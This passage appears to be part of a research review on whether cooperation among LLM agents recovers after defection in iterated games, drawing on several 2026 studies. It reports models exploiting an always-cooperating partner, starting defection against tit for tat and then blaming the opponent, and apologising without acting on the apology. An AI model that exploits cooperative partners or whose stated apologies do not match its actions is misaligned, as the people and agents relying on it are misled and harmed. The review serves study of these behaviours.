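When a Llama 4 Scout agent with a two-round history played the trust game against one with an 80-round history, the agent with the shorter history cooperated 32 per cent of the time and the other 4 per cent. The two players have different roles in this game, and the results always list the agent with the shorter history as player 1, so its role may explain part of the difference.

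Next, the researchers trained Mistral-7B on reasoning from the public goods game that used forward-looking language. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation rate then rose from 85 to 100 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma, from 35 to 100 per cent in the trust game and from 17 to 96 per cent in the traveler's dilemma.

Liu and colleagues conclude that looking ahead protects cooperation, but the model may simply have learned to cooperate, because 98 per cent of the training examples ended in cooperation. The cooperative move had the same label, A0, in the public goods game, the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, according to the paper's appendix. The traveler's dilemma is the best evidence against simple copying, because its cooperative move has a different label. But the model could still have learned a general preference for cooperating without learning to think further ahead. Matches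 between copies of such a model cannot show how easily a defector could exploit it.

The researchers also had the models choose without writing their reasoning, which often reduced the decline in cooperation. In the trust game with 80 visible rounds, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100 per cent of the time without reasoning and 7 per cent with it. In the prisoner's dilemma, Mistral-7B's decline disappeared. But GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation still fell to 25 per cent, so the decline can occur without written reasoning. Removing the reasoning can also reduce cooperation. In the public goods game, Gemma 3 12B cooperated 53 per cent of the time with reasoning and never without it.

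Liu and colleagues argue that agents stop cooperating because a long record of defections makes them think less about the future, though part of this explanation remains interpretation. They measured forward-looking terms as a share of all forward- and backward-looking terms in the agents' reasoning. With 80 visible rounds, the average share was 0.50 in the ten combinations where cooperation lasted and 0.34 in the other 18. In GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, cooperative words were 57 per cent less frequent with 80 visible rounds than with two, while defensive words were only slightly less frequent.

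These word counts could be a result of the agents' behaviour rather than its cause. The forward-looking terms include phrases about maintaining cooperation, which agents have more reason to write while they are cooperating. The backward-looking terms include "pattern" and "consistently", which are natural words for describing a long record.

### Mistaking tit for tat for always defect

An agent may also fail to restore cooperation because it misjudges its partner. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das and Dube (2026) studied this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it answers. The model played 250 matches of 30 rounds, 50 each against always cooperate, always defect, a random player, tit for tat and grim trigger. The prompt showed the last ten rounds but did not name the game or the opponent's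 strategy.

After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers asked it to identify its opponent's strategy and its own move, and recorded the probability of each answer. The model typically settled on an answer about the opponent's strategy 29 per cent of the way through its reasoning against always defect, and 88 per cent of the way through against tit for tat. It usually settled on a move only at the end.

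As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly mistook tit for tat for always defect, and its probability of defecting rose above one half. In almost half of the rounds against tit for tat, its final identification of the opponent was wrong. In 94.6 per cent of those rounds, it had identified tit for tat earlier in the same reasoning. When it identified tit for tat correctly, it tended to cooperate.

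Tit for tat never defects first, so the model must have started the defection in these matches. It then treated the opponent's retaliation as evidence that the opponent always defected.

Some of these errors were unavoidable given the information in the prompt. After ten rounds of mutual defection, the visible record is the same for tit for tat, always defect and a grim-trigger player that has begun to punish. As Das and Dube acknowledge, a wrong answer in such a case is not necessarily a reasoning error. The model can identify its opponent only by cooperating again.

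A model stuck in mutual defection risks few points by trying to cooperate. Suppose 20 rounds remain at payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the model cooperates twice before deciding whether to continue. If the opponent always defects, the model loses 2 points compared with continued mutual defection. If the opponent plays tit for tat, the model loses 1 point in the first round and gains 2 in each of the other 19, for a net gain of 37. If these are the only two possible opponents, the model should try cooperation when the chance of tit for tat is above 2/39, or about 5 per cent. A model that is nearly certain its opponent always defects will not try. Das and Dube found that the model's confidence grew during a match whether or not it was right.

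A longer history could help an agent restore cooperation, because it would show that the opponent once cooperated and began to defect only after the agent did. But in Liu and colleagues' experiments, more history usually reduced cooperation. An agent may therefore need the early part of the record to recognise reciprocity, yet respond mainly to the many defections that follow.

Identifying the opponent correctly does not always lead to cooperation. The model learned to exploit a player who always cooperated. In one match, it cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23. Defecting was the best reply, as it was for GPT-4 against its scripted partner.

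Some evidence suggests that the mistaken belief causes the defection. The model's belief about its opponent tended to change before its choice of move did, and removing single sentences from its reasoning changed its later predictions. But something in the record could have changed both the belief and the move. A more direct test would be to tell the model that it faces tit for tat and check whether it then cooperates.

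### Apology, compensation and the next move

If agents can exchange messages, one that has defected can apologise and offer to make up for the loss. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested whether cooperation follows an apology in Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3. Two copies of the same model were assigned an outcome for the previous round: CC, CD, DC or DD. Each then decided whether to apologise, in at most 30 words, and chose a reason such as remorse or repairing trust. After seeing each other's decisions, both made one more move.

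The payoffs were penalties, so lower numbers were better. In the standard version, each player received 2 for mutual cooperation and 6 for mutual defection, while a lone defector received 0 and the other player 10. Two other versions changed the penalty for mutual cooperation or mutual defection. In the harshest version, each player received 5 for mutual cooperation, so steady cooperation was no better than taking turns defecting, which also averaged 5.

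In the first experiment, apologising carried no penalty. Some agents saw only the latest outcome, while others also saw the outcome before it and whether either agent had apologised then. In the second experiment, an agent that apologised could also take over part of the other's penalty. For example, if only one agent defected, it received a penalty of 0 and the other received 10, so taking over 5 would leave each with 5. Across both experiments, the researchers collected 8,640 pairs of decisions.

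The agents' apologies did not reliably predict what they did next. Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even after mutual cooperation. Mistral Large 3 apologised after being exploited, then kept defecting even when its partner cooperated. After a lone defection, mutual cooperation followed apologies with compensation in GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not in the other two models.

The last result does not show that compensation restored cooperation, because the agents chose whether to compensate, and those that did might have cooperated anyway. To measure the effect, the researchers would have to assign compensation at random and compare the next moves with and without it. The second experiment also had only 30 pairs for each combination of model and previous outcome, spread over three sets of payoffs.

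The stakes were also lower than in a repeated match. The agents had not experienced the betrayal, and the experiment ended after the next move. A transfer changed the penalties they saw but did not affect any later payoff. The experiment cannot show whether agents that both cooperated would have kept cooperating.

### Failures close together and far apart

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) followed agents for longer and in a different game. Four agents must escape a room by combining the answers to four puzzles into a password. Each agent knows the answer to one puzzle. For the other three, it can see which agents have endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself. An agent can pay one coin to check an answer, or volunteer a password. A wrong password kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates an agent at random.

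Three of the four agents ran on the model being tested, and the fourth followed a script that set when it gave wrong answers. Chen measured trust by how much less often the agents paid to check a teammate's answers than copies of the same model with no memory of earlier games. With a teammate that was always right, four of the six models reduced their checks by roughly 60 to 85 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3.

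When the teammate failed in two consecutive games after three reliable ones, the models resumed some of their checking. Claude Opus 4.6 rose to 2.5 checks per game, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 2.2 to 2.9. Checking declined as the teammate became reliable again, but most models did not return to their earlier low within the 11 games.

The spacing of failures mattered as well as their number. The next table shows the share of the agents' checks that went to the scripted teammate's puzzle. If the agents checked all four puzzles equally, this share would be 25 per cent.

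| Teammate's failures | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One, in the first game | 25% | 25% |
| Two, far apart | 24% | 37% |
| Two, in adjacent early games | 57% | 53% |

Two adjacent failures made the agents much more suspicious of their teammate than two failures far apart, even though the second of the spread-out failures was more recent. Chen suggests that the agents summarise their experience as a story, and that two failures in a row better fit the story of an unreliable teammate. Timing may explain some of the difference, because the average for spread-out failures includes many games played after only one failure, while the average for two early failures includes very few.

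A good record before the failures affected the models differently. In games 9 to 11, Claude Opus 4.6 aimed 39 per cent of its checks at a teammate that had failed twice after three reliable games, compared with 55 per cent when both failures came early. GPT-5.1 instead checked the teammate more if it had started reliably, with shares of 92 and 82 per cent. Each schedule with failures ran only ten times per model, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

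Checking more did not always make agents safer. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked almost six times per game even when its teammate was always right. It earned the least in every scenario with failures, and 99 per cent of its deaths came from the penalty for not volunteering a password.

The scripted teammate made errors but gained nothing from them, so Chen measured trust after unreliability rather than exploitation. An agent in the prisoner's dilemma also cannot buy information about its partner, so it has to risk being exploited to find out whether the partner will cooperate.

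In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) used the choices of agents based on Gemini Pro in two market games to estimate how much weight each agent gave to the others' payoffs. This weight fell almost to zero immediately after another agent stopped cooperating. In their fitted formula, the weight depends only on the latest deviation, so it would recover as soon as the other agent cooperated again. But one of their prompts told agents to punish exploitation in the next round, so the drop may partly reflect instructions.

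### Which studies observed a recovery

These studies measured different things, and a high score on one measure does not imply a high score on another. The table compares the studies most directly relevant to recovery.

| Study | How cooperation or trust broke down | What the researchers measured | Evidence of a return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akata and colleagues | A scripted partner defected once | GPT-4's moves in the next nine rounds | None with the original prompt; cooperation resumed after a note about mistakes |
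| *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* | The agents chose to defect | Cooperation right after mutual defection | Rare |
| Liu and colleagues | The agents chose to defect | Share of cooperative moves over the match | No separate measure of recovery |
| Das and Dube | The model defected against tit for tat | Beliefs and intended moves during reasoning | No separate measure of recovery |
| Ufeoshi and colleagues | The experimenters assigned the last outcome | Apology, compensation and one further move | One round of mutual cooperation in some cases |
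| Chen | A scripted teammate gave wrong answers | Paid checks in later games | Partial return of trust, in a different game |

Only Akata and colleagues observed a model returning to cooperation after a defection in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. But the model, GPT-4, was playing against a program that kept cooperating, so whether cooperation returned depended only on GPT-4.

The overall cooperation rates in Liu and colleagues' experiments do not measure how often agents recovered. In a 500-round match, a pair that cooperates for the first 100 rounds and then defects permanently has a cooperation rate of 20 per cent. A pair that repeatedly cooperates for one round and defects for four has the same rate, although it returns to cooperation every five rounds and the first pair never does.

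The five models that nearly always cooperated in that prisoner's dilemma would be good candidates for a test with a forced defection. Running the test once with the last two rounds visible to the models and again with the last 80 would show whether a longer memory slows recovery.
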